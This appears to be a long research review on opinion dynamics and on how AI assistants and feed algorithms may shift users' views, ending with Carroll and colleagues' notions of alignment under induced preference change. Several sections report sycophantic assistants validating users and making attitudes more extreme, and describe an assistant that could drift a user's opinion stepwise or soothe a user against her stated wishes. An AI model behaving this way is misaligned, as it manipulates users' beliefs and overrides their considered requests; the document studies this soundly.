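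If people move a constant share of the way toward each opinion they encounter, the most distant opinions cause the largest shifts, as in DeGroot averaging. If that share declines smoothly with distance instead, separate clusters last only if something else keeps scattering people's opinions, such as the random switches that Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues added.

### Measuring shifts in the laboratory

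*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports the most direct test. In its first study, 89 sociology students in Groningen gave their opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100, on 31 issues without a correct answer. Each student then saw one other person's opinion on an issue and answered again, and did this seven to nine times with new issues and people. Across 617 such exchanges, the average shift grew roughly linearly with the distance between the two opinions. By the fitted equation, students moved about 2 points towards an opinion 20 points away and about 17 points towards one 80 points away. The researchers found no sign that influence weakened at large distances.

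In the second study, 100 students exchanged opinions with partners in real time. In some rounds, the researchers tried to make them dislike their partner, for example by revealing that the partner had acted selfishly in a game. On average, the students still moved towards opinions far from their own, and they moved away about as rarely as in the other rounds (9% against 7%).

About half of the students' answers didn't change at all, but unchanged answers were most common at small distances. In the quarter of exchanges with the smallest distances, 75% of answers stayed the same, compared with 50.5% in the next quarter and 50.8% in the more distant half. With a cut-off, unchanged answers should have been most common at large distances. The pattern also counts against cut-offs that differ from person to person, because the share of unchanged answers would then rise as distance passed one person's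 bound after another.

Part of the straight-line pattern could be noise. Suppose a student whose settled opinion is 50 happens to answer 60, sees an opinion of 20, and then answers 50. She seems to have moved 10 points towards an opinion 40 points away. If she had happened to answer 40 first, she would seem to have moved 10 points away from an opinion only 20 points from hers. Random variation therefore makes influence seem to grow with distance. A comparison group that answered twice without seeing another opinion would have shown how large this effect was. Noise can't explain everything, though, because in the second study's ordinary rounds 35% of answers moved towards the partner and only 7% moved away.

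The participants may also have assumed that the other person was a fellow student, which could have made them more receptive. The result is good evidence against a universal cut-off in polite, anonymous exchanges between students, but not against one in arguments between political opponents.

### Confidence and factual questions

An experiment with factual questions gave a result closer to bounded confidence. In *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013), 59 people answered 15 general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Each then saw another participant's answer and confidence and could revise their own. The distance between the two answers is their difference divided by the person's own first answer, so someone who guessed 100 and saw 150 was at a distance of 0.5.

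People mostly kept their answer when the other person's answer was less than 0.3 away, and often became more confident in it. Influence was strongest at distances between 0.3 and 1.1, and weaker but still present beyond that. Even beyond 1.1, most people compromised if the other person was much more confident than they were. Overall, people kept their answer 53% of the time, compromised 43% of the time and copied the other answer 4% of the time. Those who compromised moved 40% of the way toward the other answer on average.

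This looks more like a smooth decline than a cut-off, and the way distance was measured makes it harder to interpret. If answers can't be negative, a lower answer can never be more than 1 away, so every distance above 1.1 involves an answer more than twice the person's own. There were also few exchanges at such distances. And it makes sense to ignore a wildly different answer to a factual question because it is probably a mistake, but that reason doesn't apply to most disagreements about values.

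Very confident people often became less confident after seeing a distant answer, even when they kept their own. A model that tracks only x would show no influence on those who kept their answer, but they may be easier to move next time.

Other experiments also disagree about distance. *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* (2019) reports an estimation experiment with the constant-share pattern, in which people's adjustments grew linearly with their distance from the average estimate. Mäs found the same pattern in an online experiment on opinions, reported in *An empirical study on micro influence and macro dynamics of opinion formation*. Starnini and colleagues review an experiment by Chacoma and Zanette in which differences in confidence, not in opinion, determined whether people kept their answer, compromised or copied. They also review an experiment by Balietti and colleagues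 on redistributing wealth, in which people were more likely to converge with a peer they felt close to. This result supports weaker influence between dissimilar people, but not a cutoff beyond which influence stops.

### Fitting an influence function to Facebook users

Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, estimated a function that allows for a constant share, a smooth decline or repulsion. If d is the distance a person perceives between her opinion and an argument's position, on a scale from 0 to 1, her shift towards the argument is

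(α − β · d) · d

Here α is the share of the gap she would close if distance didn't matter, and β is how quickly that share falls as distance grows. If β is zero, the share is constant. If β is larger than α, she moves away instead of closer when the distance exceeds α/β.

The researchers recruited 199 Dutch Facebook users interested in politics and showed them short arguments about development aid and tax deals with multinationals. They estimated α at 0.209 and β at 0.259. With these values, the largest shift is about 4% of the scale, at a distance of 0.4, and influence reaches zero at about 0.8, with weak evidence of repulsion beyond that. In a follow-up a week later, with fewer participants, the estimated shifts were larger and influence reached zero at about 0.73.

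The estimates are uncertain, and the version with β predicted people's immediate shifts no better than a version with a constant share. A second study, with 272 people and arguments written by earlier participants, found no clear influence. People who read an argument changed their answers about as much as people who read nothing. The data therefore fit a smooth decline, but they don't establish one, much less a cut-off.

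The wording of an argument mattered more clearly in the first study. When an argument appealed to moral concerns typical of the reader's political side, the fitted model predicted a shift towards it, however far the reader's view was from its position. For the most right-wing readers, the model predicted a shift away from arguments framed in terms of harm and fairness, which tend to appeal to the left, even when those readers had nearly agreed with the argument's position. This difference had largely disappeared a week later, but it suggests that a person's "bound" may vary with how an argument is worded.

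### Looking for bounds in online data

Social media offer far more data, though they mostly show who interacts with whom. Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (*Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, 2026) studied replies in a Reddit politics forum over 24 months, replies to Italian tweets about Covid vaccination, and Twitter follower links among people discussing six contentious American topics. They estimated each user's opinion from the text she wrote or the news sites she linked to, and measured the gap between the lowest and highest opinions among the people she replied to or followed.

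On a scale from 0 to 1, the median range was 0.19 for the vaccination tweets, between 0.29 and 0.36 on Reddit depending on the month, and between 0.29 and 0.56 for the six American topics. These ranges were generally narrower than if users had chosen the same number of contacts at random, so people tend to engage with opinions near their own. This tendency was strongest in the follower networks.

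These ranges are not reliable estimates of ε. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a user who replied to two random people would have an average range of 0.33 even with no cut-off. Luan and colleagues' random comparison takes this into account, but the raw ranges don't. Also, around 40% of Reddit users had an opinion outside the range of the people they replied to, so the range often wasn't a band around the user's own opinion. Only 3–9% of users, depending on the dataset, had steadily fewer contacts at greater distances from their own opinion.

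A reply can also be an attack, and someone may follow a politician without agreeing with her. Luan and colleagues therefore describe a range of engagement and make no claim about how opinions change. They note that an earlier analysis, which followed the Reddit users over time, found only limited support for the way bounded-confidence models update opinions.

### Why opinions alone don't reveal ε

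Even perfect records of everyone's opinions may leave ε undetermined. In the example of six evenly spaced people, B, C, D and E keep their opinions in the first round whether ε is 0.21 and they hear people on both sides, or 0.1 and they hear nobody. Only A and F respond differently to the two values. Everyone's starting and final opinions narrow ε only to a range, since any ε between 0.219 and 0.25 leads to the same two clusters.

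With real data, a researcher also has to know what each person saw. If a user never moves towards opinions more than 0.3 away, she may be ignoring them, or her feed may never show them to her. Luan and colleagues make the same point about algorithms and about opinions that are rare in a network.

Averaging over people can hide cut-offs too. Suppose each person moves halfway toward any opinion within her own bound and ignores the rest, and bounds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.4, 60% of people respond, so people close 30% of the gap on average. At 0.9, they close 5%. These match the figures for a smooth decline in the table above, though each person has a sharp cut-off. To tell a smooth decline from individual cut-offs, researchers have to show the same person opinions at many randomly chosen distances, and measure how much her answers vary when she is shown no opinion.

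The distribution of opinions across a population is a weaker test of these models. Starnini and colleagues describe European survey data in which this distribution barely changes from year to year, although individuals often change their answers. On political topics it often has five peaks, with one in the centre, one at each end and one between the centre and each end. The basic models fit these data poorly because opinions in them eventually stop changing, and few people end up at the extremes if opinions start evenly spread. Letting people change their opinions at random solves the first problem. However, several influence rules could produce similar peaks, and some peaks may come from the way people use a numbered scale.

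### Would an assistant face the same cut-off?

None of these experiments used an assistant as the source of an opinion, so an ε measured between people may not apply to assistants. It could be wider for an assistant that sounds confident, because in Moussaïd and colleagues' experiment, confident partners influenced people whose opinions were further from their own. It could be narrower if users distrust the company's motives or doubt that software can judge a question of values. Eder and colleagues found that people prefer assistants that share their opinions, which suggests that the distance between opinions matters, but doesn't show how far apart they must be before influence ends.

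Most laboratory experiments also showed people only a number, whereas an assistant gives arguments. Starnini and colleagues review an experiment by Mäs and Flache in which exchanging arguments could explain polarisation without any repulsion. An assistant can choose and word its arguments to suit the user, much as the aligned moral appeals on Facebook were suited to their audience.

An assistant can also change how far its answers are from a user's opinion. Suppose a user's opinion is 0.3, and she moves halfway towards any opinion within 0.21 of her own. An assistant that always answers 0.8 has no effect on her. If it always answers 0.2 above her current opinion, she reaches 0.7 after four answers, and 0.8 is then within her range. An assistant that had learned to overstate each user's opinion slightly could do this without any planning. Luan and colleagues propose that platforms use a similar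 technique for a good purpose, showing users content near the edge of their range to widen it.

Real users' opinions might not keep shifting at the same rate. Takács and colleagues found much smaller shifts after a second round of influence than after the first, which is a problem for any model that assumes a constant response over many rounds. Still, a cut-off that prevents a fixed opinion from influencing users may offer little protection against an opinion that adapts.

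### What the models are for

Modellers can reply that they never meant to forecast anyone's opinions. Starnini and colleagues say such work often aims to find a few principles that are enough to generate a pattern, such as polarisation. On this view, a bounded-confidence model succeeds if it shows that lasting disagreement doesn't require hostility, and it can do that without a measured value of ε.

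Simple models can also expose faulty intuitions. *Job Done?* (Liu, Mäs and colleagues, 2023) combined bounded confidence with repulsion between people on bad terms, in deliberately stylised settings. Strengthening the attraction between people on good terms or weakening the repulsion sometimes increased polarisation. Anyone who assumes that more attraction must bring a population together has to explain why these cases don't apply.

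This defence is reasonable but limited. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues accept that leaving randomness out of a model makes a mechanism easier to understand. But they argue that a prediction which holds only without randomness has little scientific value, because nobody can test it in the real world, where there is some randomness. Starnini and colleagues say that models need tested assumptions and verified predictions to guide policy.

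Keijzer and colleagues combined a model with experiments. In their model, exposing people to more distant opinions could either reduce polarisation or increase it, depending on how easily disagreement repelled them, so experiments needed to measure that tendency. With the values estimated from their first study, wider exposure brought simulated opinions closer together. That conclusion depends on the estimates, which the second study didn't reproduce.

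If the models only isolate a mechanism, they still support claims about what can happen. A moderate assistant can split a group whose members ignore opinions too far from their own, and a wider confidence bound can leave two clusters further apart. But the consensus thresholds of 0.19 and 0.27, the expected number of clusters and the permanence of a split are then not reliable predictions about real populations.

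Even without a cut-off, averaging cannot push opinions beyond their original range, and a selective feed slows agreement. The effect of a shared assistant, however, depends heavily on whether people have a cut-off. With a bound of 0.21, an assistant fixed at 0.3 left the six people in two clusters. If everyone responded to every opinion, as Takács and colleagues' results suggest, the same assistant would bring all six to 0.3. The main danger would then be everyone adopting the assistant's position, rather than the population splitting into separate camps.

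## What experiments have measured in users

Researchers can measure whether people move towards a learner's outputs, and whether the shift lasts, without knowing ε. Their experiments differ in how much of the loop they cover. In the shortest ones, people see one output or have one conversation, then answer questions that measure its effect on them and sometimes how much they liked it. Longer trials repeat the exposure for weeks and can show whether the effect grows. To cover the whole loop, researchers would have to track the opinions of people whose feedback updates the learner and compare them with people whose feedback leaves their learner unchanged. None of the experiments described here does that, although two come fairly close.

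### Switching a feed on and off

In the summer of 2023, users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the experiment tested the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off.

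| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative attitudes to policies and current events (combined index) | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 percentage points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 (not significant) |
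| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | no significant change | no significant change |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

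The algorithm showed users somewhat more conservative posts than the chronological feed did (17.1% against 14.6%), more posts by political activists and far fewer by news outlets. People who switched to it started following conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Users kept following these accounts after switching the algorithm off, which would explain why switching it off had so little effect. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

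In the single-user news model, if the recommender began to pick articles at random, each article would close 30% of the distance between the reader's opinion and her new resting point, so most of the recommender's effect would disappear within a dozen articles. On X, attitudes didn't move back in seven weeks. This result is compatible with the model because people whose follow lists still include the same activists aren't getting random articles.

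Following an account is a form of user feedback, and here it changed what users saw later, so the experiment captured most of the feedback loop. But Gauthier and colleagues compared two whole feeds, which doesn't isolate the effect of a feed learning from its users. A fixed algorithm that favoured conservative activists could have produced the same shift.

### Null results on other feeds

Before the X experiment, the best-known result was that feed algorithms had no detectable political effect. Gauthier and colleagues summarise a large study, run with Meta during the 2020 US election, in which researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Users engaged less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related studies on Meta's platforms found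 that like-minded content was common but found no effect from it. Research on YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles.

The Meta result agrees with the X experiment, because it also comes from switching an algorithm off. Stronger interventions have had effects. Researchers changed X users' feelings about the other party by using a browser extension to move hostile partisan and anti-democratic posts up or down in their feeds. Leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In a similar experiment during the 2020 election, it reduced participants' reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

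A trial can miss drift if most of it happened before the trial began. In the rent example, the assistant would eventually move the user from 0.30 to about 0.43, but she would already be at 0.42 after five rounds. An experiment that started then would find almost no further change. Taking the assistant away wouldn't reveal the earlier change either, because nothing in those equations would return her to 0.30.

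A trial can also be too short to detect a gradual change. If a learner shifted users' opinions by 0.02 standard deviations a week and the effect never slowed, the shift would exceed a full standard deviation in a year but would be only 0.06 after three weeks. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 4,400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small. The time needed also depends on the kind of attitude being measured. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may shift within weeks, while political identities may take much longer.

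All of this explains how drift could exist despite a null result, but it isn't evidence that it does. The results would look the same if the learner had no effect. Someone who believes in hidden drift should therefore predict where it would appear. One prediction is that people new to an algorithm will change more than people used to it, which is what happened on X. Another is that effects will grow in longer trials, which still needs testing.

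### One conversation with an assistant

Most experiments with assistants are much shorter. Tomašev and colleagues cite two. In an early one, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to write with language models that favoured one side of a policy issue, and the writers' own views shifted measurably. In the other, by Costello and colleagues (2024), short dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Drift requires effects to last until the next round, and this one evidently could. But the dialogues were meant to persuade, so an ordinary assistant's influence might fade sooner.

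*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments covering 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, which agreed with people, made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conversations with a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. A one-sided selection of facts caused the change in attitudes, while people's enjoyment came from validation. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, so they were unlikely to correct for the sycophantic chatbots' influence.

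If enjoyment and influence have different causes, training on likes would mainly reward validation. Users' attitudes would become more extreme only to the extent that one-sided facts accompanied the validation. These results leave open the possibility that a company could, in practice, train an assistant to be warm and still give both sides.

Standard assistants may have little effect on political attitudes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models, and that attitudes shifted only with models made explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable.

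Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, those who had talked to the endorsing assistant rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply, and the differences were larger. Telling people that the reply came from a human instead of an AI did not significantly change either judgement.

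These are large effects for one conversation, but the comparison doesn't establish which assistant caused them. The endorsing assistant may have made people more convinced, or the disapproving one may have made them less convinced. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral assistant because people often took neutral replies as approval. They set the sycophantic assistant to endorse users as often as leading commercial systems do.

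Confidence can also rise on a question with a right answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. The 105 who worked with an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident between the first round and the third, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The paper attributes this to a sycophantic assistant picking examples that fit the user's current guess. These examples agree with the guess whether or not it is right, so they provide little evidence, but the user treats them as support. People who received random examples of the true rule saw numbers that contradicted their guesses.

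### When a sycophantic assistant brings people together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports the broadest test. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. For each decision, they first reported which way they were leaning, then got no assistant, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

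The ordinary assistant gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it reduced the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no assistant. The gap shrank significantly in ten of the 30 tasks and grew significantly in one. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gaps would grow. The more sycophantic assistant reduced the gap less, but it didn't widen it compared with no assistant.

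This is probably because the ordinary assistant also told people things they hadn't considered. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved their accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate two comparisons. With everything else fixed, a more sycophantic assistant tends to leave people further apart or more sure of themselves. Compared with no assistant, an ordinary one has had no detectable effect on political attitudes and a moderating effect on decisions. Both comparisons matter for the loop, because the first indicates where training on approval might lead and the second indicates how assistants affect people now.

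The decisions may also be less familiar to users than the political topics. Someone may never have thought about how to split an investment but has probably heard the arguments about gun control many times, so an assistant has more new information to offer about the investment. Repeating a decision over several weeks would show whether the moderating effect persists once the assistant's arguments are familiar.

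### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a longer trial in which they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. People with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers used a second model to remove validating language from the neutral assistant's replies, so they could separate the effect of affirmation from the effect of not being challenged.

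People with the sycophantic assistant came closer than the neutral group to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of seven), although they spent no less time with other people.

The trial provides little evidence that effects on judgement accumulate. With the sycophantic assistant, participants' certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the sessions and was no higher than with the neutral assistant. The sycophantic assistant had no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how participants compared themselves with the average person, whereas Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots inflated people's self-image after brief conversations. The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted. Of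 the measures taken at each session, only feeling understood by the AI rose over the three weeks, and it rose faster with the sycophantic assistant.

In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not increase blame of the other side in a conflict or reduce perspective-taking, compared with a neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the difference in results supports the suspicion that some of the effect they found came from the disapproving assistant.

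This trial tested repeated exposure but not the feedback loop, since the assistants' instructions never changed and their memory was reset after every conversation. The main outcomes were about relationships, so the trial doesn't show whether people's opinions changed. Still, a stronger inclination to ask the AI is a change in preference that the AI caused. This matters for the loop because someone who asks more often gives a learning assistant more feedback and more chances to influence her.

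### What people reward

The direction in which user feedback moves an assistant depends on which answers people approve of. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

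In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, however, people found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. The paper suggests that current models may already be close to the amount of validation people like best. If so, training on approval should not make assistants much more sycophantic than they are today, at least for decisions like these.

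These experiments give only indirect evidence about k, the factor in the earlier equation by which an assistant overstates its user's opinion. They varied how much the assistant agreed with and flattered users, and an assistant can agree warmly with a moderate view without exaggerating it. To estimate k, researchers would have to show people answers that take many positions on both sides of their own and see which they like most.

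### An algorithm that learned from people

In the other study that comes close to the full loop, Glickman and Sharot's (2024) *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, the learner does learn from people. The researchers asked 50 people to judge whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people judged 53% of all the groups to be sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as sad.

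They then had new participants make 300 judgements, each time seeing the network's answer after giving their own. Before seeing any of the network's answers, this group called 49.9% of the faces sad. By the last block of trials, they called 61.4% sad. Participants answered before seeing the network's response to each group of faces, so they had acquired its bias and weren't just copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change.

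The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. If the faces gave no usable clue, the most accurate policy would be to predict the more common answer every time, which turns a 53% majority into 100%. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random labels, 53% of them "sad", after which it classified every group as sad. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias, it stayed at 53%. A model can therefore amplify a slight majority without being trained to increase engagement or flatter users. User feedback on opinions is noisy too, so a shared assistant that always gives the answer most people liked could also amplify slight majorities.

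People changed their answer in 33% of cases when the AI disagreed with them, and in 11% when another person did. Part of the AI's influence came from its being labelled as an AI. When the researchers said that the network was a human participant, people ended up answering "sad" 55% of the time instead of 61%. In another experiment, on judging moving dots, people underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. The influence isn't harmful in itself, since an accurate algorithm made people's own judgements more accurate.

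In this experiment, a network trained once on data from one group and then influenced a second group. Nobody retrained it on the second group's shifted answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing, as drift would require, or level off. The task also had a correct answer, unlike most questions of preference.

### How much answers change without a learner

Any such experiment needs a baseline for how much people would have changed anyway. Keswani and colleagues provide one, having found that participants contradicted their earlier answers about kidney patients 6–20% of the time. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared twice in every session. This design let the researchers separate changed answers to the same question from changes in how someone weighed the patients' features.

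Both kinds of change occurred. Of the 404 participants, 153 were relatively unstable in both respects and 147 were relatively stable in both. Weights fitted to two sessions tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the least stable participants, a model trained on one session usually predicted their later answers less accurately as time passed, even though no assistant was influencing them.

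The researchers could not tell from choices alone why people changed. Someone who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired or worked out what she really cared about. An assistant that updates from her answers would treat both cases the same way.

This instability also makes induced changes hard to detect. Suppose 13% of people change their answer to a repeated question without any learner, and a learner raises this to 16%. Detecting the difference from one question per person would take about 2,200 people in each group. The average shift is usually a better measure than the number of changed answers, because most random changes cancel out in the average. But the average may not move if a learner makes supporters more supportive and opponents more opposed, so researchers need to measure shifts relative to each person's starting opinion.

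A person whose first answer happens to be more extreme than her usual view will tend to give a more moderate one next time. Without a comparison group, this could hide an assistant's amplification of people's views or make the assistant appear to moderate them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* avoids this problem by comparing people who had an assistant with people who had the same initial leaning but no assistant.

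### How the results compare with the models

Amplification has the most support, but only under certain conditions. Assistants made to agree with users and present one side's facts pushed attitudes towards the extremes in a single conversation, as the models predict for answers that overstate the user's view. Ordinary assistants didn't do this in the experiments on political attitudes or decisions. On X, attitudes shifted mainly in one direction. If the shift was mostly among Republicans and independents, and Democrats didn't move, the gap between Democrats and the other two groups will have grown on those issues, even though the groups' feelings about each other didn't change.

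Cheng and colleagues may have observed anchoring, since participants were less willing to make amends after an assistant endorsed their conduct than after one criticised it. But because the comparison was with a critical assistant, we don't know whether participants would have reconsidered without any assistant. A direct test of Tomašev and colleagues' prediction would need users with good reason to change their minds, and assistants that learned about the change quickly or slowly.

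Two of the experiments found something like convergence, which a shared assistant also produces in the models. In the decision tasks, people with opposite leanings moved closer together, and in the face task, people's judgments moved towards those of a single biased algorithm. The first result seems to come from useful information and the second from a shared error, but a model that records only the distance between people would not distinguish between them.

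The models' predictions about consensus and polarisation have not yet been tested for assistants, including odd ones such as a moderate assistant splitting a group in three. Whether a population ends in one cluster, two or many depends on how people influence one another, but the experiments compared individuals. If a few hundred people scattered across the United States use a sycophantic assistant, their friends and colleagues mostly don't. Researchers would have to assign whole communities to different assistants to test the predictions.

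### An experiment on the whole loop

The existing studies already contain most of the parts that a full experiment would need:

| Study | Exposure | Opinions or judgements | Does the system learn from these users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | brief conversations | political attitudes and certainty | no |
| Cheng and colleagues | one reply or conversation | being in the right, willingness to make amends | no |
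| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | separate chats about different tasks | decisions | no |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations over three weeks | mainly relationships and advice-seeking | no |
| Glickman and Sharot | 300 judgements | faces, tracked throughout | no, it learned once from other people |
| Gauthier and colleagues | seven weeks of ordinary use | political attitudes, surveyed at the end | users' follows changed their feeds, but the study did not isolate learning |

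The missing part is a comparison that isolates learning. Comparing an assistant that updates with a frozen one isn't enough, because an assistant whose answers keep changing might affect people even if the changes have nothing to do with them. A better comparison gives some users an assistant that updates just as often, but from the feedback of another user who started with a similar opinion. Participants would be assigned at random to one of four groups, which gives three useful comparisons:

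| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Frozen assistant against no assistant | ordinary influence, with no loop |
| Assistant trained on another user's feedback against a frozen one | the effect of answers that keep changing |
| Assistant trained on the user's own feedback against one trained on another's | the effect of the loop |

Researchers would measure each person's opinions several times before the assistant arrives, to find out how much her answers vary, and then every week or two in surveys unconnected to the assistant. They would also rate the position of the answers each person receives, because Tsirtsis and colleagues' results suggest that the assistant's stated opinion is no substitute. By recording users' opinions (x) and the position of the assistant's answers (m) separately, and continuing to survey people who stop using their assistant, researchers could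 tell whether approval rose because users' opinions shifted, the assistant's answers shifted or dissatisfied users left.

Experiments should include some issues on which people have no settled opinion. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) used ranked-choice voting, a lesser-known policy, as the topic of an experiment on sycophancy and biased search results. Opinions on a topic like that would have more room to change than opinions on gun control. Including a familiar issue as well would show whether established attitudes hide the effect.

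To test for anchoring, the researchers could give a random half of each group new, accurate information partway through, such as the results of a city's trial of the policy. If the assistant anchors people, those whose assistant learns slowly should respond less to the information, or respond and then return to their earlier views. After some months, the researchers would remove everyone's assistant, then survey people again one and two months later to see which changes persist.

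Such a trial would need about 1,600 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, or about 800 if a good measure of starting opinions predicts half the variation in later ones. Four groups of 800 would be fewer people than Gauthier and colleagues kept in their study for seven weeks, so a trial of that size is possible. If the loop's effect is much smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, only a company would have enough users to detect it.

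Studying clustering would require a second version of the experiment, in which groups of perhaps 50 people discuss an issue on a forum for several weeks. Some groups would have no assistant, some would share one that learns from everybody, and in others each member would have a personal one. The researchers would compare the number of clusters and the average distance between members. Each group counts as a single observation, so even 60 groups, or 3,000 people, would give only 20 observations per condition. By showing members opinions at random distances from their own, the researchers could also estimate ε for people and for the assistant in the same population whose clusters the model is meant to predict.

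Deliberately letting an assistant shift people's opinions raises an ethical problem that gets worse the longer the trial lasts. Researchers would need to get participants' consent in advance, avoid issues where a changed opinion could do serious harm, and stop if opinions moved further than planned. Companies already take part of this risk without measuring it. Slingshot AI could also have tested for drift in the three-week trial of its mental-health chatbot by asking users a few questions about their opinions before and after, and by keeping one group on a frozen version.

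## Whether induced preference change is an alignment failure

A trial that found drift in users' preferences would not settle whether the drift was wrong. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developer trained it to maximise users' future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than pressing them to eat well. So it soothes Alice, and she returns to fast food without guilt. She ends up truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

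Suppose Alice initially values a week of soothing at −10, but values it at +10 once she has been soothed, and values a week without it at 0 in either state. Ten weeks of soothing are then worth −100 by her initial preferences and +100 by her later ones. The best policy is never to soothe her if we judge by her initial preferences, and always to soothe her if we judge by her later ones.

Carroll and colleagues call such a setting normatively ambiguous. EU_θ(π) is the expected total value of a policy π over all rounds, with every round scored by the preferences θ. A setting is unambiguous if the same policy has the highest EU_θ for every θ the person could come to have, and ambiguous otherwise. Alice's setting would be unambiguous if the same policy ranked first under both of her sets of preferences, even if it ranked first by a wide margin under one and a narrow margin under the other.

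### The same numbers with the opposite intuition

The mathematics alone can't identify the right policy, because a welcome change in preferences, like the piano pupil's, can have the same rewards as Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energised and then wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who would side with Bob as he was before his conversion would side with the energised Diana. A rule that uses only the formal structure has to treat the two cases alike, so if those intuitions are right, it gets one of them wrong.

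Carroll and colleagues are not sure that nudging Diana is right, because she may have good reason to want to be left alone. The argument requires only that the right answers could differ.

The description leaves out facts that matter, such as the falsehood of the conspiracy theories and the benefits of exercise. But if those facts are included, the case is decided by them and by somebody's judgement of their importance. A learner that has only ratings may receive the same ratings from both people. Nor can the developer settle the case by asking how strongly each version of Bob objects. If the original Bob knew he would be outvoted, he could change his −100 to −1,000, and the converted Bob could inflate his own figure in return.

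### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which preferences to use when scoring an assistant, and call these rules notions of alignment. The table applies them to Alice, assuming that she would stay worried without the assistant and that her worries return whenever it stops soothing her. These assumptions make her case formally the same as Bob's, so the verdicts on Bob also apply to her.

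| Notion | Preferences that score each round | Soothe a worried Alice? | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | hers in that round | yes, if it lasts more than two weeks | rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | hers at the end | yes, even for one week | ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | hers at the start | no | keeps her soothed if she starts that way |
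| Myopic reward | hers now, for the next round only | no | favours clickbait and rules out long plans |
| Natural shifts reward | those she would have had without the assistant | no | gives no credit for helping her change for the better |
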